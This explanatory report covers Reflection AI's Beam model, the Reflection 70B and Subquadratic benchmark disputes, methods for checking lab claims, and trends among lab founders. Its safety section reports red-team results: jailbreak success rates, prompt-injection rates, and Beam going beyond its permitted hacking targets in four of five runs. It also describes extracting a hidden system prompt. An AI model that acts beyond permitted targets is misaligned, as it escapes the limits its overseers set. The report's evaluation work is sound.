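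Reflection claimed that this let Beam match Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computing. The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token times the number of tokens. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, 1.7 times as many as Beam, so for the claim to hold, GLM-5.2 must also need about twice as many tokens to finish a task. Reflection called the figure an approximate comparison, not a measured cost.

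Early results from Artificial Analysis also suggested that Beam used unusually few tokens for its level of ability. But Marshall noticed that the company's October chart of scores and token use left out DeepSeek, whose V4.1 Flash uses only 16 billion parameters per token when generating text. Antonoglou said that Beam compared favourably with that model, but customers cannot check this without token counts for both models on the same tasks.

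### The company's scores and the independent ones

The technical report does include V4.1 Flash in its tables of scores. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | Beam | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.1 | 63.8 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 43.3 | – | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
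| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 39.3 | – | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.0 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 90.9 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 16.3 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 23.4 | 14.3 |

Reflection's claim that Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2 is fair. Across all the tables, Beam leads on six of the fourteen tests that both models have scores for, and most of the differences are small. But Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3, which beats Beam on all thirteen tests they share. The tables have many gaps where rivals' results were not available, which suggests that Reflection copied at least some rivals' scores from elsewhere. The test conditions may therefore differ.

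Reflection says that Beam "advances the Western open-weight frontier". In the company's tables, Beam outscores Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on most tests. The tables leave out Muse Spark Open, a larger model that Meta released the day before Beam's weights came out. Meta called it the most capable American open model.

Artificial Analysis has scored Beam on two versions of its Intelligence Index, which is the main reason published gaps between Beam and the best open model differ.

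| Version of the index | Beam | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3.2, in October | 30 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 46 | 16 |
| 5, in November | 18 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46–47 | 28–29 |

FutureSearch's profile of the company gives Beam's newer score of 18 but the older gap of 16 points. Adding them puts the best open model at 34, which is far too low. The newer gap is larger partly because version 5 uses harder tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken the lead.

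The independent scores fit the company's own figures reasonably well. In Reflection's table, Beam is 8 points behind Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench but 25 behind on DeepSWE, where every model scores lower. An index made of difficult tests should therefore show a wide gap. On version 5, Beam also beats the first Inkling but not Inkling 2 Small. Beam is respectable for a new lab's first model, but it is far behind the best model anyone can download.

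### Safety results

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In its safety framework, "Limited" means that the model gives attackers no material help beyond what similar open models give. As with Inkling, the rating depends on which models people can already download.

A biology test supports the rating. On 200 questions about laboratory work, Beam scored 48.5%, well above the 33% reference score given for expert biologists. However, seven of the other twelve open models in the comparison did better, and Kimi K3 reached 59.3%. The questions test knowledge and troubleshooting, so a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through a real experiment.

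Two outside companies tested Beam before its release. One of them, Irregular, gave it private hacking challenges. Beam's average success rate was between 43% and 60%, depending on the type of task, but it completed none of the longer operations. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help and did not materially change the threat.

Gray Swan used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts to get harmful help from Beam in each scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most of the others. Gray Swan also gave Beam a hacking exercise that the model could complete only by going outside the permitted targets, and Beam did so in four runs out of five.

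Beam looks better on Reflection's own safety benchmark, where it refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones on sensitive subjects. But Reflection used a scoring system much like the benchmark's to reward Beam during safety training, so Beam, unlike its rivals, had in effect been trained for the test.

In another of the company's tests, a simulated user began with an innocent task and gradually introduced a harmful one. Beam complied with the harmful task in 14.5% of cases, compared with 37.0% for Inkling, 7.0% for Kimi K3 and 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

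The biology and hacking results are better evidence than Beam's refusals for deciding whether to publish it, because they measure what the model can do, and users can retrain an open model to stop refusing.

### Could eleven days change the decision?

Much of the testing took place before the preview. The contractors Handshake and Mercor spent 1,500 hours trying to make Beam misbehave, but they worked throughout its development and also tested earlier versions. Reflection does not seem to have said how much of the contractors' testing, or of the outside companies' work, took place between 5 and 16 October.

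Eleven days is long enough to find a serious fault and postpone a release, or to make small repairs. For example, Reflection tested Beam on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. One standard attack worked 3.1% of the time, but only 0.3% after Reflection added a short warning to the instructions in its own agent software. A lab can write such a warning in an afternoon, but people who run the weights with other software don't get it automatically.

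Eleven days is too short for deeper repairs. The main reinforcement-learning run alone took four weeks, and the company would have had to test the model again afterwards. The preview users also could not help much with the risks specific to open weights, because without the weights they could not see how dangerous Beam became when someone retrained it.

Before its final tests were complete, Reflection had also told the public that it would release the weights. Withholding them would have disappointed customers while Meta released a rival model and Nvidia considered a deal. The release did not require government review, because the White House had exempted American open-weight models in August. An extreme test result might still have stopped the release, but the preview looks more like the last stage of a launch than a period when Reflection was still deciding whether to publish.

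Eleven days was defensible for Beam because stronger models were already free to download and the outside tests found no unusual danger. The larger model now in training will need more time if it comes close to the strongest open models. Mistral allowed 23 days for Large 4. Reflection could also publish its evidence earlier. Its full technical report came out 34 days after Beam's weights, too late for anyone who found a problem in it to stop the release.

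## Disputed first models and how outsiders test a lab's claims

Independent scores for Beam were reasonably close to Reflection AI's own, but outside results do not always match a developer's. In September 2024, people who downloaded the unrelated Reflection 70B got results far below those its developer had reported. In May 2026, the Miami start-up Subquadratic claimed to have removed one of the main costs of running language models, but only users it approved could try its model.

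### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the writing start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on 5 September 2024. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* reports that Shumer called it "the world's top open-source model" and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

Shumer had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rather than training a model from scratch. VentureBeat reported that he used synthetic data from a start-up called Glaive, and he later disclosed a small investment in the company. The fine-tuning was supposed to teach the model to find and correct mistakes in its reasoning before answering. The idea was plausible, and OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, a week later.

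Shumer's reported score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, looked odd from the start. Researchers suspected that more than 1% of the official answers were wrong. If so, a model that solved every problem correctly would score below 99%.

Because Shumer had published the weights, others could rerun the tests. Artificial Analysis found that the downloaded model scored about the same on MMLU as Meta's older Llama 3 70B, and well below the Llama 3.1 model that Shumer had started from. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, replaced the files and gave some testers access to a private API. The API did better, though still not as well as he had claimed, and Artificial Analysis pointed out that it could not tell which model the API was running.

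Some users concluded that the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Report*, a Hugging Face thread started by gileneo, lists the evidence. Users had gotten the API to reveal its hidden instructions and to give answers that suggested it was Claude. They had also examined how it split text into tokens, which differs between developers. If a user asks for a long, unusual word and limits the answer to ten tokens, a Llama model and a Claude model will stop at different letters.

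A model trained on text that Claude wrote can learn to call itself Claude, much as Grok picked up a reference to OpenAI's policies. But that training would not change how a Llama model splits text into tokens, so the token evidence is harder to dismiss.

Davison reports that Shumer apologised after five days, writing that he "got ahead of himself". Shumer later conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024). In early October Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem with the weights, the training data and the code for training and testing. The table gives the original and corrected scores from VentureBeat (2024), in per cent, next to Meta's own figures for the model Shumer started from. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

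| Test | Claimed in September | Corrected in October | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.9 | 86.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| HumanEval | 91.0 | 89.0 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| IFEval | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

Chaudhary blamed the inflated mathematics scores on a bug in how the test code handled responses from an external API. He said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked to host the model, replied that at least four had changed. The fall on HumanEval is only three of its 164 problems and could be chance, but the nine-point fall on MATH is too large to be explained that way.

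The corrected scores are less impressive when compared with Meta's figures. Reflection 70B had almost no lead over the ordinary Llama on GSM8K or IFEval, and led by less than three points on MATH. It still led by 5 to 9 points on the other three tests, assuming similar test conditions.

Chaudhary denied that the API had used Claude or filtered any words. He admitted that he could reproduce some of the strange answers, but said the API had run on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to the code or servers. A Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model to give those answers. The October files don't show what Glaive's server was running in September, so they can't resolve the dispute.

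### Why long inputs cost so much

Subquadratic's claim concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on information from other tokens. Ordinary "dense" attention compares every token with every other. An input of 1,000 tokens requires about a million comparisons, 2,000 tokens require four million, and a million tokens require a trillion. Doubling the length quadruples the work, which is what "quadratic" means. (Most language models compare a token only with earlier ones. This halves the numbers but not the rate at which they grow.)

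The rest of the model processes each token separately, so its computation only doubles when the input doubles. This part accounts for most of the computation on short inputs, and few users notice how much attention adds. Attention accounts for the larger share once inputs get very long, so developers limit the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, or use a search program to pick out the passages that seem relevant.

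Sparse attention is an older way to reduce computation. Each token attends to only some of the others, and if that number stays fixed, doubling the input only doubles the computation. The difficulty is choosing which tokens to attend to. A program that scores every candidate to find the best ones still makes all the comparisons, though each one takes less computation.

In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues say DeepSeek's recent models have this problem. They calculate that in DeepSeek-V3.2 the selection step starts to use more compute than the attention step at about 52,000 tokens, and uses 16 times as much at a million. Subquadratic says its own method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, keeps both steps linear, so doubling the input doubles the compute.

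### What Subquadratic claimed in May

The company behind SubQ launched on 5 May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026), its chief executive at the time, said that its architecture had handled 12 million tokens in research and needed almost 1,000 times less attention compute than other leading models. The company offered an API, a coding agent and a search tool in private beta, but published neither the weights nor a technical paper.

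The saving applies only to attention. Suppose attention takes 80% of the compute needed to process a long document, and a new method cuts that part by a factor of 64.5, the company's later figure for a million tokens. The whole job then needs 20% + 1.2% = 21.2% of the original compute, a 4.7-fold reduction. The launch post also gave a puzzling figure of "63% less compute" alongside a 52-fold gain in speed. The later figure suggests that somebody wrote "63%" instead of "63 times".

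*Real company. Unverified claims* (Cuth, 2026) examined each claim Subquadratic made at its launch. One unnamed outside party had confirmed two scores for the version that customers could apply to use. The more striking results came from a research version, and Subquadratic had run each test only once. On MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find and combine several facts in a long text, the research version scored 83, but the customer version scored 65.9, below the 74 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

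Cuth compared Subquadratic's launch with Magic.dev's announcement in August 2024 of a model with a 100-million-token context window and a similar gain in efficiency. Magic raised more than $500 million, but Cuth found no sign 21 months later that anyone outside the company used the model. Others compared Subquadratic with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. Cuth thought that went too far, because Subquadratic had real funding, a real chip contract and at least some outside confirmation.

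The researcher Will DePue questioned the claim that attention's compute grows linearly with context length. In a post collected by backlist (2026), he asked why the lab stopped at 12 million tokens if attention really needed so little compute.

### The company's reply and the first outside tests

Subquadratic responded in June with the technical report and a new model, SubQ 1.1 Small. The report partly answers DePue. Long inputs also fill memory, and above about 8 million tokens the numbers inside the model became too small to represent in the computer's usual format. Those limits would remain even if attention took almost no compute.

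According to the report, one attention layer at a million tokens needs 252 × 10¹⁵ operations with dense attention and 3.9 × 10¹⁵ with Subquadratic's method. At 12 million tokens, the model processes 0.13% of the possible token pairs, or about one in 770, which the company describes as "nearly a 1,000x reduction". The operation counts and the 0.13% figure are both consistent with each token attending to about 16,000 others at any length, which would reduce compute roughly 64-fold at one million tokens and 770-fold at 12 million.

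Ramirez and colleagues do not explain how the model selects those 16,000 tokens, which would be the new part. They write that the mechanism is "outside the scope of this report". Without a description, code or weights, nobody else can confirm that the selection step is linear.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) also disclosed that the company had started from an existing open-weight model rather than pretraining its own. It replaced the attention and trained the result on about a trillion more tokens. This doesn't contradict the launch claims, which were about attention, but it means that much of the model's knowledge probably came from another developer. Subquadratic did not name the original model, so readers cannot tell from the converted model's score of 85.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond whether the conversion improved the original or damaged it.

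Subquadratic hired Appen, which supplies training data and evaluations, for outside confirmation. In *Technical Benchmark Brief*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) hid a fact in a long text and asked the model to return it, repeating the test 50 times at each text length. The model succeeded every time at one and two million tokens, and 98% of the time at six and 12 million.

That is good evidence that the system can find a single fact in a very long input, although this is among the easiest long-context tasks. But Appen's brief attributes the two longest results to a "nano variant", whereas Subquadratic lists them as results for SubQ 1.1 Small. The two models may be closely related, but a customer who received Small could not assume that it would do as well.

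Appen also reported that the model solved 89.7% of 1,055 programming problems, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts worked (pass@4). A problem that the model gets right one time in three has an 80% chance of passing under that rule. The Next Web wrote that the independent results backed up much of the company's claim. That was generous, because Appen's brief covers answer quality but includes no measurements of compute or speed.

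The company also changed which tests it emphasized between the two announcements. In May it promoted its MRCR scores. In June Ramirez and colleagues wrote that versions with better MRCR scores often did worse on realistic work, so they now relied more on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks. This may well be true, and labs should drop misleading tests, but the change also removed a benchmark on which the company's available model had trailed GPT-5.5.

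On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic released Savant, which has a context window of 4 million tokens. Alex Whedon, who has replaced Dangel as chief executive, told Dotson (2026) that he wanted customers to get used to 4 million tokens before the company moved to 12 million. Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* describes the model as generally available, while Subquadratic's *We build frontier models that scale efficiently* labels it "Early Access".

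Outsiders can roughly test the central claim by timing a lab's API. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the first token arrives after 10.28 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45.00 seconds with 4 million. Four times the input took 4.4 times as long, but it would take nearly 16 times as long if dense attention accounted for most of the computation. Anyone with access can repeat this test, though the result isn't conclusive, because a company can hide extra work by using more chips for longer inputs.

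No outside test of Savant seems to have appeared yet, but there is one of Snap, another Subquadratic product, which makes short decisions such as which tool an agent should use. Snap 1.3 ranked first on an index of such models with 77 points, one point ahead of two rivals, according to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026).

That shows the company can make a competitive product, but Snap's window is only 384,000 tokens, so it doesn't test the claims about millions of tokens. One of its gains came from answering fewer questions. On a set of very hard questions, the new version attempted 22%, down from 50%, and got 2% right, down from 9%, yet its score rose because the test penalises wrong answers.

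### Checking a claim in order

An outsider should check a claim in the order below, because the later checks are of little use if an earlier one fails.

| Check | With the weights | With an open API | In an invitation-only release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the model it is said to be? | Yes, the tester holds the files | Only by indirect signs | Invited users can look for the same signs |
| Can others reproduce the score? | Yes | Yes, while the lab keeps that version running | Invited users only, if their terms let them publish |
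| Were test questions in the training data? | Good evidence, but proof needs the data | Some evidence, from new questions | The same evidence, from invited users only |
| Did rivals get the same attempts and tools? | Anyone can rerun both models | Anyone can rerun both models | Invited users can rerun them; others rely on the lab |
| Who chose the testers? | Anyone can volunteer | Anyone can volunteer | The lab |
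| Who paid them? | Depends on disclosure | Depends on disclosure | Depends on disclosure |

When a release is invitation-only, people without an invitation cannot run the first four checks. Nearly everyone who argued about Subquadratic in May had no invitation.

Outsiders need to confirm which model they are testing before they check its scores, because a reproduced score is useless if it came from another model. Reflection 70B's private API failed this check. Testers who have the weights mostly avoid the problem, although the lab may still serve customers a different model.

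To reproduce a score, a tester also needs the exact instructions, settings and program that marks the answers. Chaudhary's bug was in that program, so someone who copied it without reading it would have copied the error.

Contamination is harder to detect. A tester who has the weights can compare how well the model predicts each question's original wording and reworded versions of it. If the model predicts the original much better, the question was probably in its training data. With only API access, the best method is to ask new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. Chaudhary said he had found no significant overlap between Reflection 70B's training data and the benchmarks, and because he published the data, others could check.

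Unequal test conditions can make a losing model appear to win even when every reported score is accurate. The Grok 3 chart did this by comparing the most common of Grok's 64 answers with a rival's single attempt. Access to tools also affects scores, since a model that can run code should do better on problems involving arithmetic than an equally good model that can't.

Who tests a model and who pays them affect which results reach the public, even if the results themselves are correct. A lab can hire a tester for the benchmarks it expects to do well on. FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, shows why disclosure matters. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on it. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

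The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. It was a different version of the model, and the earlier test had allowed more computation, so the result does not prove that OpenAI misused its access. But an outsider could not have distinguished between these explanations in December, when only OpenAI had the model.

Even with a model's weights, outsiders cannot verify some claims, such as the stated cost of training DeepSeek-V3. The public cannot check any claims from an investor demonstration like the one SSI gave Nvidia.

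### Sampling error and picking the best result

Even an honest, reproducible score is uncertain, because a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks a model might face. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that gets a fraction p of n tasks right, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model solves 60% of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's true success rate on such tasks probably lies between 50% and 70%. A rival that scores 66% may be no better. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and even with 1,000 tasks it is about 3 points.

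The formula is inaccurate near 0% or 100%. Appen's 98% is 49 successes out of 50, for which a more suitable formula gives a range of about 90% to nearly 100%. The perfect results at one and two million tokens are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Selective reporting makes matters worse. Suppose a lab tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best result. On average, chance alone will put that result 1.54 standard errors above the variants' true score. The table shows the effect for variants with a true score of 60%, each tested on its own sample of 100 tasks.

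| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 65.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 69.8% |

If all the variants take the same 100 tasks, they share some of their luck, because an easy set raises every score. This makes the excess in the winner's score smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The lab can correct for it by testing the winner again on fresh tasks and publishing that score.

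A lab can inflate its benchmark scores without intending to deceive anyone. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* notes that developers use benchmark scores to make every training decision, including which version to release. If a lab picks its final version by its score on a public test, that score will be slightly too high.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, examined about two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few large developers could test several variants privately before a launch and choose which to make public. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

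The researchers showed how much luck affected the ratings by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069.

They also found that the site gave some companies far more data than others. By their estimate, OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from users' comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received just under 30%. In an experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test, which uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge. The result does not show that votes on the site would have changed as much.

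LMArena, which runs the site, disputed many of the numbers. It said any developer could test models privately, and that it published a score only for a model the developer then released. It also rejected the paper's simulation of the effect, arguing that variants really do differ, so a developer that releases the one people like best is simply choosing a better model.

That is a fair reply to part of the criticism, because picking the best variant is normal product development. But some of the winner's margin comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about 13 points too high. That is enough to gain several places when the leaders are close together. New votes after the release should gradually correct the error, as long as old votes count for less.

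Llama 4 also showed that LMArena's rule about released models had not worked. Meta announced that an "experimental" version tuned for conversation had placed second, but people could not download that version. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules after saying that Meta had not followed its policy as intended. Cohere competes with the companies that the paper criticised, but the Llama 4 ranking does not depend on the paper's analysis.

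### The independent testers

Outsiders who cannot test a model themselves usually rely on other testers. Besides Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the Arena, the main ones include METR, an American nonprofit best known for estimating the length of tasks that models can complete, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangerous capabilities. Labs also hire specialists, as Reflection AI did with Irregular and Gray Swan.

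| Tester | What it measures | Access it needs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Combined benchmark scores, speed and price | API or weights | Subscribers and clients |
| Arena | Which answers people prefer | API, sometimes before release | Venture investors and clients |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics and other hard tests; trends in AI | API or weights | Mainly charitable donors, with some commissions |
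| METR | Length of tasks completed; risks from autonomous AI | API; internal information for risk reviews | Donors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | API, often before release | British government |
| Appen, Irregular, Gray Swan | Often what the client asks for | What the client provides | Often the lab itself |

None of these funding sources fully removes conflicts of interest. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* offers custom benchmarking of models and hardware, so the companies it ranks can also be its customers. Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in LMArena, has also backed several labs on LMArena's leaderboard. Donors and governments have less at stake in any one ranking, but a tester they fund still has a reason to stay on good terms with labs if it depends on them for early access.

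For a new lab, Artificial Analysis is usually the quickest source of a comparable score. Version 5 of its index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis says 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. It had already increased the weight of such tests in September "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

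Private questions make contamination less likely, but readers cannot check them for errors and have to trust the tester. They offer less protection when the tester sends them through an API, because they pass through the lab's own computers, where the lab could in principle keep them and train on them. A tester who has the weights can run the model on separate machines, so the lab never sees the questions.

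## Where founders and researchers come from, and what moves them

Investors in a new lab usually have no independent test results, so they look closely at where the founders worked before. Google DeepMind seems to have supplied more of these founders than any other lab. Radical Ventures counts over 40 neolab founders from there, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Some founders advertise the connection. Jeff Dean's pitch deck for Discovery Loop listed founders who came from Google, including Yang Zhilin of the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to 雷峰网's *Jeff Dean 创业路演 PPT，惊现 34 位创始人，谷歌系人才占领半壁江山*.

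### Counting labs and founders

Radical counts more than 40 neolabs, which have raised about $40 billion. By its figures, they raised about seven times as much in the latest year as the $5.3 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised before ChatGPT. That is about $37 billion, or nearly the whole total. Such counts go out of date quickly, and Radical has a stake in the subject because it has invested in several neolabs, including World Labs, Decart and Inherent, and co-led Discovery Loop's seed round.

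Leonis Capital, also an investor, counts 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024. Its list in Founder Park includes Chinese companies and makers of humanoid robots, drugs and autonomous defence systems. Leonis sorts the labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how soon a success would bring in money.

| Leonis's label | Cost of testing the idea | Time to revenue | Labs | Share of money | Examples |
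|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | High | Long | 60 | 60% | Superintelligence labs without a product, humanoid robots |
| Strategic | High | Short | 24 | 30% | Frontier models sold through an API |
| Venture | Low | Short | 26 | 8% | Small models, formal reasoning |
| Grant | Low | Long | 9 | 2% | Safety research, AI for science |

Only 16 of the 119 labs disclose any revenue. Nvidia owns shares in 34 of them, more than any venture firm does.

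Leonis also traced the backgrounds of 284 founders. That is about 2.4 per lab, so Leonis probably counts only the few people at the top. Radical does not say whom it counts. Many of Leonis's American founders had worked at Google, OpenAI or Meta, while in Europe DeepMind was the main source. Chinese founders more often came from universities, much like DeepSeek's staff.

Most people who leave Google DeepMind move to another large lab. Neither investor's data shows what most people do when they leave a large lab, but Zeki Data, a British firm that doesn't appear to invest in labs, tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies using public information. It leaves out managers and executives, so it misses some of the people most likely to start a company. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the past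 year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At most 40% can have started a company, joined a smaller one or done something else.

DeepMind still hires more of these people than it loses, but the ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Growth explains part of the difference. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind, and a company that more than doubles each year has few long-serving staff to lose.

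Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, who made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Those percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell. At two arrivals for every departure, DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

In 2025, the venture firm SignalFire measured the share of employees who stayed at each company for two years, among those hired at least two years earlier. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to Dataconomy. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). These figures predate Meta's hiring drive in the summer of 2025. Anthropic had also hired far fewer people than Meta by 2023, so its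 retention rate is based on a smaller group.

### Labs that raised money before showing a model

The table lists some of the larger early funding rounds of 2025 and 2026. The figures for Ineffable Intelligence come from *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026), those for Mirendil from *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026), and those for Discovery Loop from *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). The rest come from press reports at the time.

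| Lab | Founders | Came from | Money raised | Research bet | Output when it announced the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | Liam Fedus, Ekin Dogus Cubuk | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million, September 2025 | AI that learns science by running real experiments | No public model |
| Humans& | Andi Peng, Eric Zelikman and three others | Anthropic, xAI, Google, Stanford | $480 million, January 2026 | AI that helps people work together | No public model |
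| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and colleagues | Meta and elsewhere | About $1 billion, March 2026 | World models, which predict what will happen next in an environment | No public model |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Reinforcement learning instead of copying human text | No public model |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur, Harsh Mehta | Anthropic, and Google before that | $200 million, June 2026 | AI that does an AI researcher's job | No product |
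| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Automated research in machine learning, science and engineering | Early results, shared with a few companies |

Most of these labs are betting that the large companies have neglected something. Silver argues for reinforcement learning. Radical Ventures summarises this school of thought as holding that a model trained on human writing can only recombine what people already know, whereas a system that learns by trial and error in a simulator could discover things nobody has written down. Mirendil's motive is more commercial. Dina notes that the big labs use AI to speed up their own AI research, but their terms of service bar customers from doing the same. Mirendil wants to sell that ability to outsiders, such as a university biology group without machine-learning staff.

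Discovery Loop has published the most about its progress. Dean writes that the company has built its own software for storing code, scheduling chips and running experiments, and has completed more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve its models and systems. He also says its staff are at least ten times as productive per person as people he has seen elsewhere.

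The infrastructure claim is easy to believe, because Dean and Ghemawat built much of the software that Google runs on. The other numbers are weak evidence of results. A loop can finish without finding any improvement, and Dean doesn't say how he measured productivity or whom he compared with. Only the small group of companies that have seen early results could judge them.

Some founders have shown a model without announcing how much money they raised. In August 2026 Anima Anandkumar, who had criticised OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-2, and Benedikt Jenik launched Accelerated Understanding, which builds AI for physics. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, the model handled five trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about five million times as many as leading language models usually accept. The comparison is loose,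 since a measurement in a physics simulation usually carries much less meaning than a word. A better test would be how accurately the model predicts physical systems.

### The disputed title of "cofounder"

The number of founders at Ineffable Intelligence depends on whether Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur, counts as a cofounder. According to company records cited by Kahn, Rose set up the business in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. A month later Rose no longer had significant control of the shares, and he stepped down as a director in July. A company spokesperson said Rose had helped Silver, a friend, get started, but that Silver does not consider him a cofounder.

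In September, six people who had recently joined Ineffable appeared as cofounders. Constantin (2026) covers them under the headline *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. None of the six set up the company, but one of them, Heather Gorham, had been involved early as a partner at Flying Fish, the venture firm that wrote Ineffable's first cheque.

A company can use the title to show that a recruit is senior, and the recruit may value it almost as much as pay. But it makes founders harder to count. Four of the six people who received the title later came from DeepMind, so Ineffable has either one DeepMind founder or five, depending on whether the later titles are included. Dean uses "founding team" even more broadly, for all 43 people at Discovery Loop, although he names only four founders.

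### Why researchers leave

Money is the obvious reason to move. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers also expect AI to take over part of their work and want to sell their skills while those skills are still scarce. Others wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible stock market listing. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

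Researchers also care about having chips and controlling how they are used. A large lab has to divide its compute among many projects, so a researcher with an unfashionable idea may wait a long time to test it seriously. Leonis argues that outside investors give that researcher a separate budget. This explains why researchers would leave even a very rich company. Google has more chips than any start-up, but Silver could not decide how Google used them.

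Publication matters too, especially to people who came from universities. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. Zeki told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment and retention got worse around the same time. A former DeepMind engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". ChatGPT's success also increased competition for staff in those years, so the new publishing rules may have had only a small effect.

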